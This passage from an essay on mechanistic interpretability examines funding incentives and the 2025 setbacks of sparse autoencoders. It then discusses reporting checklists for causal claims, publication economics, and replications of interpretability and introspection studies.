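None of these incentives clearly rewards finding one mechanism instead of several. Recruitment comes closest, because a striking result that people can grasp quickly is a better advertisement than a complicated one. The wish for better models pushes the other way. A company that uses its own findings to repair its models has a reason to get them right, because a repair based on a wrong or incomplete explanation may fail.

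Regulation could favour reassuring explanations. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies might design safety evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass. They don't extend this warning to interpretability, but a company would face a similar temptation if it used an explanation of how a model works internally to convince a regulator that the model was safe.

Their count leaves out work that the companies never released as papers. They consider mechanistic interpretability relatively safe to publish, unlike some research on defending models, which could help attackers. But companies may also withhold results that would help competitors, or decide that writing a paper is too much trouble. A result that takes 40 pages to explain is more likely to go unpublished for that last reason than one that fits in a diagram, so a company's published work could be tidier than its unpublished work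 without anyone intending it.

### One feature for each concept

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good test of these suspicions because they attracted a lot of attention before a series of unfavourable results appeared. Single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and one common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept gets its own direction rather than its own neuron. If only a few concepts are active in any one piece of text, a second network, the SAE, may be able to separate them.

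For a list of activations $x$, the SAE calculates how strongly each feature in its dictionary is active, and then uses those strengths to rebuild the original activations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the features' directions. In the standard early version, training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

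The squared term measures the error in rebuilding $x$, while the sum penalises active features. A larger $\lambda$ therefore gives a description with fewer active features but usually a larger error. Researchers hoped each feature would match one concept, such as a language or a famous building, so they could explain a model's behaviour with a short list of recognisable concepts.

In October 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used an SAE to turn 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The following year, Adly Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied SAEs to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Delaney and colleagues, Templeton's team found features related to unsafe code, bias, deception and power-seeking, and could change the model's behaviour by turning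 features up or down. Templeton's team acknowledged that these results made it plausible that the method would be useful for safety, but did not establish that it would be. By early 2025, according to Open Philanthropy, SAEs were the most widely studied approach to finding features.

Training an SAE penalises the total strength of its active features, which can leave a feature inactive on some inputs it seems to represent. Suppose that a model represents the word "short" with two directions at right angles, one for "starts with S" and one for the word's meaning. An SAE with a separate feature for each would need both at strength 1, for a total of 2. It could instead learn one combined feature that points halfway between them, and rebuild the same activations with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The combined feature incurs a smaller penalty, so training favours it, and the "starts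 with S" feature stays inactive on "short". A researcher might label that inactive feature "starts with S" without noticing the exception.

AISI lists this fault among the problems it wants researchers to solve and describes the result as classifiers with "holes". The feature looks clean because training penalizes every active feature.

### The corrections of 2025

In early 2025, several groups tested whether SAEs learn one feature per concept, as researchers had hoped. Patrick Leask and co-authors compared SAEs of different sizes by adding features from a larger one to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE already covers what a feature represents, adding the feature duplicates information and makes the rebuilt activations less accurate. If the feature represents something new, the rebuilt activations become more accurate. About a third of the larger SAE's features represented something the smaller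 SAE had missed.

The features that an SAE did find were also not necessarily basic units. Leask and co-authors trained a second SAE on the directions of an existing SAE's features, and it split many of those features into parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Whether a model has "an Einstein feature" therefore depends partly on the dictionary size a researcher chooses.

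Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same data from the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. They found that only about 30% of the features were shared across the different starting points. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats one SAE's dictionary as a complete inventory of the model's concepts, but the other 70% could still be real. If the model had 400,000 real features and each SAE found a random 131,000 of them, two SAEs would share only about 33% of their features.

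Thomas Heap and co-authors applied the random-network baseline by training SAEs on language models with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then automatically scored how well the description predicted where the feature would be active. Features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, whether or not the model has learned anything about that word. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had also inspected the features of a model with random weights, and found many that responded to single words but few others that made sense. The two findings are compatible because automatic scores may miss a difference that people can see.

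These results concern what SAE features are, while AxBench tested how useful they are. Prompting often beat interpretability methods at steering, and SAEs also did poorly at detecting concepts in a model's activations, where simple methods that use labelled examples did better. AxBench also introduced a competing method, so its researchers too had something to gain from the comparison. The assessment of SAEs as tools changed again within months. Later in 2025, Dana Arad and co-authors reported that choosing features by their effect on the output, instead of by the inputs that activate them, made SAEs two to three times better at steering and competitive with some of those rival methods.

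All of this fits the view that the methods are at fault. The dictionary size, the random starting point and the penalty on active features can each change which features a researcher finds, regardless of who funds the work. Funding could still explain why so many people used SAEs before these tests appeared. But the method's early success would have drawn researchers even if every funder had been neutral, and we can't separate the two influences using the order of events.

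### DeepMind changes course and Anthropic does not

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that, in its own tests, SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Few groups had invested more in the method, since DeepMind had released over 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models the year before.

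DeepMind's researchers reported that their own approach had disappointed them. They did so on a forum and a blog, where they didn't need to persuade conference reviewers to accept a negative result. Their report counts against the strongest version of the funding argument, that companies suppress evidence against methods they have paid for.

The example is weaker evidence about companies in general. DeepMind was not selling SAEs, and Google's business did not depend on them. The team could also change direction without losing its funding, whereas a start-up that announced the failure of its main technique might not survive. A company that publishes one negative result may also have others that it has not published.

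A month after DeepMind's announcement, Amodei published an essay calling for more work on mechanistic interpretability, which he hoped would produce the equivalent of an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years. Anthropic invested in Goodfire the same month. Amodei's optimism is compatible with DeepMind's results, because a method can fail on a task in 2025 and still lead to something useful by 2035. But it is hard to disprove a ten-year prediction with early disappointing results, and Anthropic had more of its research and reputation tied to the field than DeepMind did.

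Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are harsher. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they argue that mechanistic interpretability has absorbed talent and millions of dollars for almost no return, and that the attention it receives should depend on its record and not primarily on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". They first describe DeepMind's decision as a retreat from the field in general, but later connect it, more accurately, to SAEs.

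The field's history gives a reason to doubt that Anthropic's money is the main cause. Saliency maps, which highlight pixels in an image, excited researchers long before SAEs and spread before Anthropic existed. A 2020 paper then found that the maps barely changed when parts of the model were set to random values. In a 2021 study of BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern until the researchers tried a different set of sentences. If tidy findings kept appearing under different funders and later turned out to have exceptions, something more general must have contributed.

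Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that mechanistic interpretability attracts researchers with a taste for neat, complete accounts, whom AI researchers sometimes call "neats" as opposed to "scruffies". That taste could produce too many clean explanations even without any influence from funders, and it could affect the people who evaluate grants as well as those who apply for them.

They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out the unusual cases, where safety problems often arise. Such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth of the space that a leading model's weights fill. This is a good argument against expecting a paragraph to explain a whole model, but a weaker one against explanations of a single behaviour. For example, the six neurons that help Llama-3.1-8B follow "an" with a vowel take very little space to describe. It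 also isn't evidence of how often researchers mistake a partial account for a full one.

Hendrycks and Hiscott promote an alternative, representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and which Hendrycks has used in his own research. It is more robust to the failure of any one neuron, but it can also produce clean explanations. A single direction for honesty is as easy to publicize as a single circuit, and later work on refusal replaced one direction with several. If funding moved from circuits to directions, researchers would still be tempted to report only one.

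What grantmakers ask for also fits poorly with the claim that they simply follow Anthropic. Open Philanthropy was already favouring alternatives to SAEs in early 2025, and Schmidt Sciences later restricted funding for work on SAE design. At least in what they asked for, these funders responded to the method's weaknesses, though their reviewers may not have applied the same standards when choosing between proposals.

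### Claims that outsiders cannot repeat

The groups that found SAEs fell short of expectations worked with GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Gemma, models whose weights anyone can download. AxBench also used SAEs that DeepMind had released. Outsiders could therefore test the method without permission from the company that had popularised it.

They have less to examine when a company reports on a private model. Anthropic's "global workspace" paper, which the company released on its own site in July 2026, is one of these newer headline claims. The name recalls a psychological theory in which many specialised processes in the brain share information through a common workspace. It is easy to remember and can lead readers to picture one central place where a model does its thinking, however the researchers qualify it.

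The most direct way to check a claim about Claude's internal activity is to repeat the interventions on Claude, which only people granted access by Anthropic can do. Others can read the methods closely, test whether Claude's visible behaviour matches the explanation's predictions, or look for the same structure in an open model. Finding it there would make the general idea more credible, but failing to find it would not refute the original claim, because the two models may differ.

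This has more to do with access than motive. An honest company and a self-serving one could release the same paper, and outsiders would struggle to tell them apart. Peer review would help only a little, since reviewers seldom rerun experiments and could not rerun these without the model's weights.

### Records that would settle the matter

Grant applications could show whether funders prefer projects that promise a single mechanism. AISI received over 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Readers who did not know the outcomes could label each interpretability proposal by whether the applicants expected to find one mechanism, expected several, or left the question open. They could then compare each kind's success rate, controlling for applicants' experience and budget size.

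One round would probably be too small. AISI funded about 7.5% of applications. If proposals for single mechanisms succeeded twice as often as the others, at 15%, the rule of thumb used earlier gives the number of proposals of each kind needed to have a good chance of detecting the difference:

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.1125 \times 0.8875}{0.075^2} \approx 284$$

A programme that also covers mathematics and economics is unlikely to receive nearly 600 suitable proposals on interpretability at once, so several funders would have to pool their records. Reviewers' scores would also help, because they distinguish a proposal that narrowly missed funding from one that nobody liked.

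Funders may also influence projects after the first application. AISI's staff worked with shortlisted applicants to refine their plans. This is sensible, but it could turn "find out how this model deceives" into "find the deception circuit". Comparing the early and final versions of proposals would show whether this happens.

Progress reports are more useful for finding out what researchers leave out of their papers. Schmidt Sciences requires interim and final reports from the people it funds, whether or not they publish. An outside team could compare the mechanisms, exceptions and failed searches in those reports with the eventual papers, much as Franco and colleagues did with survey experiments. Schmidt Sciences tells applicants that its progress meetings are not evaluative, which should encourage candour. But it also says that signs of meaningful progress in the pilot may lead to a much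 larger investment, which gives everyone involved a reason to sound optimistic.

Inside AI companies, the equivalent would be a list that recorded each interpretability project when it began, then what the researchers found and what the company released. It would also need to give the reason for every unreleased result. Otherwise, a company withholding a complicated finding to avoid helping competitors build better models could be mistaken for one that prefers tidy results. If clean results from finished projects were released three times as often as mixed ones, with no commercial or security reason for the difference, the list would provide a measure of the selection that was only assumed in the earlier examples. No such list is public for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

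## What papers could be required to report

Journals and conferences can't make a company open its project records, but they can decide what an accepted paper must contain. Readers seldom learn how many behaviours a team tried to explain, which rival explanations it tested or how far it thinks its result extends. A reporting rule could give readers some of this information, whether incentives or methods are more to blame.

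### An audit of causal claims

In May 2026, Lin and Liu argued that interpretability papers make causal claims without stating the assumptions behind them. If a paper claims that certain heads produce a behaviour, patching experiments support the claim only under certain conditions, such as that patching doesn't activate a pathway that is normally idle. Lin and Liu call these conditions identification assumptions, and they take economics as their example. An economist who finds that people earn more after a training course has to explain why the difference is due to the course rather than the ambition of those who signed up. Readers expect to find this argument in the paper and can challenge it.

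One coder examined ten papers for them, covering circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing:

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly and 8 by implication, none with a stated basis |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | None in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
| Does the paper test whether its claim could be false? | None fully, 3 partly, 7 not at all |
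| Does a validation metric take the place of the assumptions? | 5 fully, 3 partly, 2 not at all |

A validation metric, such as faithfulness, measures how well an explanation fits. It replaces stated assumptions when a paper presents a high score as proof of the cause without saying what else must be true for that proof to hold. The only two papers that avoided this were critiques of existing methods.

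Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of them, but this adds almost nothing, because they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Nobody can find a section of the main text by reading the abstract. The coders also disagreed a lot. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

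$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder used each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Lin and Liu report a kappa of 0.26, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 42% of the time. When another person recoded the same papers, kappa against the settled labels was only 0.08. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation metric in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

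The ten papers are better evidence, since the coder searched their main texts, but Lin and Liu picked them deliberately and don't claim that they represent the field. The coding also seems harsh on Wang and colleagues, because it records no test that could have proved them wrong, although they reported that their circuit failed the hardest completeness tests. The audit shows that a dedicated section on assumptions is not yet standard, at least in prominent papers, but not how often authors ignore their assumptions.

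Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, name the strategy that supports the claim, such as activation patching.
3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
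5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

For the name circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the 26 heads cover every pathway the model uses for the task, that patching doesn't activate a parallel pathway, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. A reviewer could then ask about each assumption.

These rules apply only to papers that use causal language, so authors could avoid them by writing that a circuit "is associated with" a behaviour while drawing the same diagram. The rules also do little about selection, because a team that tried 40 behaviours and wrote up the neatest could meet all five requirements without mentioning the other 39.

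### Items that would expose particular errors

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, reports that researchers still often present carefully selected examples, or behaviours on which their method happens to work well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls for established reporting practices, as well as shared benchmarks. A short list could start from the errors that earlier rechecks have found:

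| What the paper would report | Error it would help to expose |
|---|---|
| How many behaviours, sets of prompts and components the team tried | A lucky or unusually tidy result chosen from many |
| The result of the same analysis on networks with random weights | A pattern that owes nothing to training |
| How the result varies with the random seed, the prompts and the type of ablation | A result that depends on one arbitrary choice |
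| Which rival explanations the team tested, including one with several mechanisms | A correct part mistaken for the whole |
| How much of the behaviour remains unexplained, and on which prompts | Exceptions hidden by an average |
| Which models the claim covers, and on what evidence | A fact about one model presented as a fact about all |

An automatic search may consider millions of subsets, so the number of attempts means little by itself. A team that uses one should describe the search and test its result on prompts the search did not use. Lan and colleagues recommend evaluating explanations on random or complete samples of the data and reporting the cases that fail.

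Random-weight networks can yield findings even though they have learned nothing. A paper that uses them as a test should report how many copies the team used and which parts of the network it randomised, since both affect how hard the test is to pass.

Papers could be required to report how results vary across seeds, prompts and ablation types, including the effects of choices that can look too minor to mention. For example, some circuit searches repeatedly remove whichever component seems least useful. If two components tie, the program has to pick one, and picking the other might have led to a different circuit. Lan and colleagues built a simple tool that uses a language model to check a written explanation against a list of such points. Their toy account of the name circuit passed most of the checks, but it left out whether the researchers had tried several starting points or explored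 ties.

The metric can matter just as much. Lan and colleagues imagine a team studying a medical model that labels patients' descriptions as urgent or non-urgent. The team scores each component only by the probability of "urgent". Suppose that patching a component raises this probability from 10% to 15%, but also raises the probability of "non-urgent" from 20% to 30%, because other words become less likely. "Non-urgent" is still twice as likely as "urgent", so the logit difference hasn't changed, but the team's metric would make the component appear to help the model recognise emergencies.

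A rival explanation has to be plausible. Comparing a circuit with random attention heads shows that the circuit matters, but hardly anyone would propose random heads as an explanation. If a paper claims that a single circuit performs a task, a better rival is that a second circuit also performs it. The team could search for a second circuit, as Chen and colleagues did in GPT-2, and report how thoroughly it searched if it finds none.

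A single percentage is not enough to report how much of a behaviour remains unexplained, because faithfulness scores change with the details of the test. Lan and colleagues mention a researcher who rechecked the name circuit using a different method, causal scrubbing, and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. A paper should therefore name the test, give the range of scores across prompts, and list any components that work against the behaviour. It should also state the unit of analysis, because different methods use different units and incompatible metrics, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out.

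### Which models a claim covers

Psychologists can't test everyone, so they study a sample and try to say which population it represents. Interpretability researchers usually study one or two models but often write about language models in general. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that researchers have no agreed way to decide which other models a finding covers. They also don't agree on what it means for two models to have the same circuit, since head 3 in one model has no particular relation to head 3 in another.

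Trott suggests five ways in which mechanisms in different models might correspond:

| Type of correspondence | What the models share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job |
| Developmental | The point in training at which the components appear |
| Positional | The layer, or the relative depth, at which they sit |
| Relational | How they connect to other components |
| Configurational | The region or geometric pattern they occupy in the weights or activations |

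He regards having the same function as the minimum requirement. The others are additional claims, and a finding might extend to new models in one respect but not another.

He tested two of them, development and position, on a very simple component: an attention head that looks at the token immediately before the current one. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of attention that head $h$ at token $i$ gives to token $j$, its score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

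$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

In a four-token sentence, a head that gives 90%, 80% and 70% of its attention to the preceding token scores 0.8, the average of the three. Trott calculated this score for every head in four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each size had nine versions that differed only in their random seed, and he measured all 36 models at 16 points in training.

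The heads appeared at about the same time in all the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. Larger models developed such heads slightly earlier and more sharply. But the heads' location varied. In the smallest model, they usually formed in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed, and the location differed even more between models of different sizes.

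A paper on these heads could therefore claim that they appear at a predictable time in Pythia models of these sizes, but it should not claim that they will be in a particular layer. Even the timing claim is limited, because Trott measured where the heads attend, not how the rest of the model uses the information, and all 36 models had similar designs and the same training data. He deliberately chose an easy case, reasoning that findings that don't carry over here are unlikely to carry over anywhere. Findings about a circuit for a complicated behaviour may carry over less well.

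Few developers release several training runs of the same model, so most authors can't repeat Trott's test on the models they care about. They can still write "in this model" when they have studied only one.

### One abstract, before and after

Suppose that a team studies how a model names the day after a given day. All the details here are invented. An abstract in a familiar style might read:

> We show that language models find the next day of the week with a circuit of five attention heads. The circuit is 92% faithful, and removing it eliminates the behaviour. Our findings show how language models reason about the calendar.

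Under the reporting rules, it might become:

> We make a causal claim, based on activation patching, about how one model with 160 million weights names the day after a given day. We studied six behaviours and report the one with the clearest first result. On four of our eight prompt templates, a five-head circuit, C, recovers 84% of the model's logit difference (71% to 92% across three ablation methods). On the other four, it recovers 38%. A second search, which excluded C's heads, found circuit D, which recovers 30% on the first four templates and 75% on the others. Together, C and D recover 93% on the first four and 88% on the others. On new prompts from the first four templates, C gives the right day 88% of the time, compared with 21% for the best circuit from 20 random-weight copies of the model and 14% for guessing. In three of five other training runs, heads in different layers perform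 the same function as C's. We did not test larger models. If patching activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use, these figures overstate the role of both circuits.

The numbers in the first abstract are all correct, but its 92% is the highest of three ablation results on the four templates that suit circuit C. With all eight templates weighted equally, C recovers about 61%. The claim narrows from "Language models find the next day with circuit C" to "C does most of this task on some prompts in one model", which is still a useful discovery. Someone trying to fix the model's calendar errors would also know to look at D.

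The second abstract is much longer, so a conference with a strict word limit might move the training runs and the random copies into the main text. The abstract should still mention the two circuits, the kinds of prompt and the single model, because many people read only the abstract.

If reviewers prefer tidy stories, a team that volunteers a less tidy account would be at a disadvantage against a team that submits a tidy one. Requiring both to report the same items would remove much of that disadvantage, which is the best argument for making the items compulsory instead of leaving them to conscientious authors. But the rule would depend on authors answering truthfully, and a reviewer can't easily check whether a team that reports studying six behaviours actually studied sixteen.

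### Whether checklists change what authors report

Lin and Liu accept that a section on assumptions could turn into boilerplate. Other fields have tried reporting checklists for years, with mixed results.

The strongest study is a randomised trial at the journal PLOS ONE. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research either to the journal's normal process or to a request for a completed checklist based on ARRIVE, a set of reporting guidelines for animal experiments. Authors had to give the page where they addressed each item. No accepted paper in either group met all 38 requirements. That is a harsh standard, since a paper with a 90% chance of meeting each one independently would meet all 38 less than 2% of the time, but compliance with the separate requirements hardly improved either.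 The only clear gain was in reporting how the animals were kept, which rose from 52.1% of papers to 74.1%.

The trial tested a weak checklist policy. Nobody compared the authors' answers with their manuscripts, and papers went on to the next stage even if the authors ignored two requests. Firmer policies may work better. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared 80 articles in Nature, which introduced a compulsory checklist, and Cell, which had none. Between 2013 and 2015, the reporting of randomisation, blinding and sample-size calculations improved at least three times as much in Nature. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes at the two journals could have contributed.

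There is more evidence from clinical trials, but it is also uncertain. *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting* reviewed 50 studies of CONSORT, the standard reporting checklist for such trials, covering 16,222 trials. Journals that endorsed it did better on 25 of 27 measures, but only seven of the differences were statistically significant, and the underlying studies were of questionable validity, according to the review.

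Machine learning conferences already use reporting checklists. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors reported eight of ten items more often than in a sample of 50 papers from 2018. Part of the gain may be exaggeration, because the 2018 figures came from people who had read the papers and the later ones from authors describing their own work. Reporting stayed flat over the year studied.

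Authors exaggerate when they report on their own work. At NeurIPS in 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but reviewers could confirm it for only 27.7%. If authors at the language-processing conferences overstated by the same proportion, about 33% linked to code, rather than the 46% who claimed to. Magnusson and colleagues also found that papers with more "yes" answers were generally accepted more often, but those with only "yes" answers fell below the trend. They suspect that some of these authors simply ticked every box. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found similar overstatement in animal research, where 18 publications from 2018 claimed to follow ARRIVE and none came close to following it fully.

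Reviewers rated papers with code as more reproducible, yet conferences accepted papers with and without code at nearly the same rate. Reviewers can learn from a checklist what a paper is missing and still have no reason to care. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that only 34% of NeurIPS reviewers said the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a submission. At two of the language-processing conferences, 77% of reviewers found the answers at least somewhat useful, although the question was worded differently.

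A checklist may also narrow a reviewer's attention. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated system that assesses interpretability research using its code and results as well as its write-up. The system's developers used a checklist to evaluate 30 pieces of work consistently, but noticed informally that the system could find more problems without one.

This evidence suggests that a short compulsory list would work better for interpretability than a long voluntary one. Each answer should include a page reference, and someone should check at least a sample of the answers. Publishing the answers with the paper, as Magnusson and colleagues recommend, would let readers do some of the checking.

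### Rules for a young field

Olah and Jermyn's defence of qualitative research suggests that a reporting rule can also keep a bad measure in use long after researchers know its flaws. If conferences had required a faithfulness score from every paper in 2020, authors might have spent their time improving a number that misses backup mechanisms.

Lan and colleagues want standards, but they take this objection seriously. They think it was good for the field to begin without fixed rules, and they propose minimal guidelines that researchers can revise at any time. They don't want anyone to rely on an auditing system before people have tested it in practice. They answer the complaint that techniques change too quickly by arguing that general approaches such as activation patching have lasted, much as good programming habits outlive particular software. They also cite biologists, who agreed in 2001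 on the minimum information to report about microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

Rules that prescribe a method or a pass mark are the most likely to favour one theory of how models work or to become obsolete. A requirement to report how many behaviours a team tried avoids both problems. "We did not test this" should also be an acceptable answer. An exploratory paper could then report a striking pattern in one network, say that nobody has yet looked for rival explanations, and avoid claiming that it has found *the* mechanism. But if reviewers reject every paper that admits to a gap, authors will learn to hide their gaps again.

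### When better research costs too much

Careful checks take time and computing power. If a conference demands too many, some researchers will do less work or choose easier questions. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (Jagadeesan and Viviano, 2025) analyses this trade-off with an economic model.

In the model, a journal wants to publish results that change its readers' beliefs enough to be worth their attention. A researcher gains 1 from a publication and pays a cost $C$, between 0 and 1, to do the study, so she will do it only if her chance of publication is at least $C$. If the study estimates some effect as $X$, and readers initially expect no effect, the journal should publish when the size of $X$ exceeds

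$$t = \min\left\{\frac{S^2+\eta^2}{\eta^2}\sqrt{c},\;\; \left|\Phi^{-1}(C/2)\right|\sqrt{S^2+\eta^2}\right\}$$

Here $S^2$ is the variance of the study's error, $\eta^2$ measures how uncertain readers are beforehand, $c$ is the cost of their attention, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The first expression is the threshold the journal would choose if research were free. The second is the highest threshold at which the researcher still finds the study worth doing. For expensive studies, the second is lower, so the journal has to publish some results that barely change readers' beliefs.

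Take $\eta^2 = 1$ and $c = 1$, and compare a quick study, with an error variance of 1, to a thorough one, with an error variance of 0.25. The net benefit in this invented example is the reduction in readers' average squared error, minus the cost of their attention:

| Study | Cost to the researcher | Share of results the journal publishes | Net benefit to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.1 | 16% | 0.13 |
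| Thorough | 0.2 | 26% | 0.33 |
| Thorough | 0.5 | 50% | 0.24 |
| Thorough | 0.8 | 80% | About 0 |

Readers are much better off with the thorough study when its cost is low, and still better off when its cost is 0.5. At 0.8, the journal would have to publish so many dull results that readers would be better off with quick, less accurate studies.

Jagadeesan and Viviano reach a similar conclusion about selective reporting. In their model, a researcher can bias her results but damages her reputation by doing so, and the best publication rule tolerates a little bias. Requiring her to commit to an analysis plan in advance is better if this adds little to the cost of research, but it can do more harm than good if it adds a lot.

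The six reporting items differ greatly in the effort and computing power they require. Counting the behaviours a team tried takes almost no effort if it keeps notes. Analysing random copies of a small model takes little computing power, but almost no team can train a large language model five more times. A sensible rule would require every team to disclose what it did, and to run the easy checks wherever its paper makes the kind of claim they test. It would require the demanding checks only when a claim depends on them. For example, a team claiming that models in general learn a circuit would need evidence from more than one model, but a team claiming only that the circuit exists in one model wouldn't need five training runs.

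Journals could also reward researchers for dull results in some other way. Jagadeesan and Viviano suggest a registry that records unsurprising findings without taking up readers' attention. If $p$ is the chance that a result is surprising enough for the journal, the researcher will do the study as long as an entry in the registry is worth at least

$$R = \frac{C-p}{1-p}$$

to her. For the thorough study that costs 0.5, $p$ is 0.26 and $R$ is 0.32, so an entry would have to be worth about a third as much as a publication. Employers and funders would have to give it that value, since a registry that nobody credits would not change what researchers do.

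The model simplifies a great deal. Its researcher estimates a single number, whereas a circuit paper makes many connected claims. Jagadeesan and Viviano also did not measure the costs at any real journal. In the model, unpublished work reaches nobody, but an interpretability team that finds a conference's rules too burdensome can publish online, where the rules don't apply.

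## What replication can correct and who would do it

Reporting rules rely on researchers to describe their own work truthfully, but even an honest team can describe its study fully without noticing a mistake in it. Someone else has to repeat the work to find the mistake, and how much they learn depends on which parts of the study they change.

### What each kind of repeat can catch

Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data to check whether it gives the reported numbers. Replication means testing the same claim with new code, data or models. Extending a claim to a new model should be treated separately, because a claim about one model can be true even if it doesn't hold for another.

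In the invented study of weekdays, the first abstract reported a circuit with 92% faithfulness. Someone who reran the team's code on the same four prompt templates would get 92% every time, because the model hardly uses the second circuit on those prompts. Someone who wrote new templates might get 38% and start looking for another mechanism. Someone who examined other training runs would find attention heads in different layers performing the same function.

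| What changes | Errors it can reveal | Errors it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reproduction) | Missing files, code that doesn't run, numbers that differ from the paper's | Bugs that give the same wrong number each time, and mechanisms that the original prompts never exercised |
| The code, rewritten from the paper's description | Bugs, and differences between the paper and its code | Flaws in the method itself |
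| The prompts or other data | Explanations that fit only the chosen examples | Rival explanations that predict the same results on the new data |
| The model | Claims that generalise too far | Mistakes about the original model |

None of these would have settled the dispute over the shuffling networks, because both teams' experiments would probably have given the same results again.

In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argued that networks are easy to fool partly because they represent more features than they have dimensions. The features then overlap, and an attacker can exploit the overlap with a small change to the input. In the summer of 2026, fellows at Second Look Research, a new group that replicates AI safety papers, rewrote the code for the paper's experiments on toy classifiers. They confirmed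 all three core claims: attacks follow the direction that the overlap predicts, networks without overlapping features are much harder to fool, and attacks carry over between networks that arrange their features similarly.

The numbers were less consistent. For networks with five internal dimensions, the percentage of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack was:

| Features per dimension | Original paper | Released code | Rewritten code |
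|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 87.2 | 97.0 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 59.0 | 66.4 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 33.5 | 36.7 | 30.1 |

The paper describes an attack that tries several random starting points, but the released code doesn't do this. With two features per dimension, the weaker attack made the network look almost impossible to fool. Someone who only reran the code would have seen a mismatch with the paper but could easily have missed the reason. The fellows also trained their networks for longer, so the attack may not explain every difference. The paper's conclusion still held, and the rewritten code's results support it slightly better than the released code's, because accuracy now falls at every step.

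The fellows then ran an experiment that was not in the paper. When two features often occurred together and the network was short of dimensions, it merged them into one direction. Researchers who assign one direction to each feature should therefore check whether a direction they have found represents two features.

### When the effect holds but the explanation doesn't

Testing a result on more models can strengthen the result but weaken its explanation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) studied whether Anthropic's models can report on their own internal states. In one experiment, Lindsey inserted the pattern for a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. In some scenarios, it correctly named the concept. In another, Lindsey told the model to think about a concept while writing an unrelated sentence.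 The concept appeared more strongly in the activations than when the model was told not to think about it.

Outsiders can't inspect the internals of Anthropic's models, so they tested models with public weights. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* found a weaker version of the second effect in one of Google's models. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* found it in 14 models with between 0.3 and 235 billion weights, and its strength showed no clear trend with model size. Since even the smallest models showed the effect, the post suggests that it comes from a simple mechanism, in which attention tags whatever concept the instruction mentions, rather than from awareness of internal states. The effect is therefore more general than the original paper could establish, but less impressive if this mechanism explains it.

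By contrast, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a null result for the first experiment on Meta's largest open Llama 3.1 model. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that Anthropic's later training makes introspection possible, but accepts that the null result doesn't prove this. The result is evidence against the assumption that all large language models can introspect, but it doesn't refute the claim about Anthropic's models.

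All three follow-ups appeared as forum posts, and one began as a final project for a training course. Small and negative results in this field often reach readers this way.

### The founding of Second Look Research

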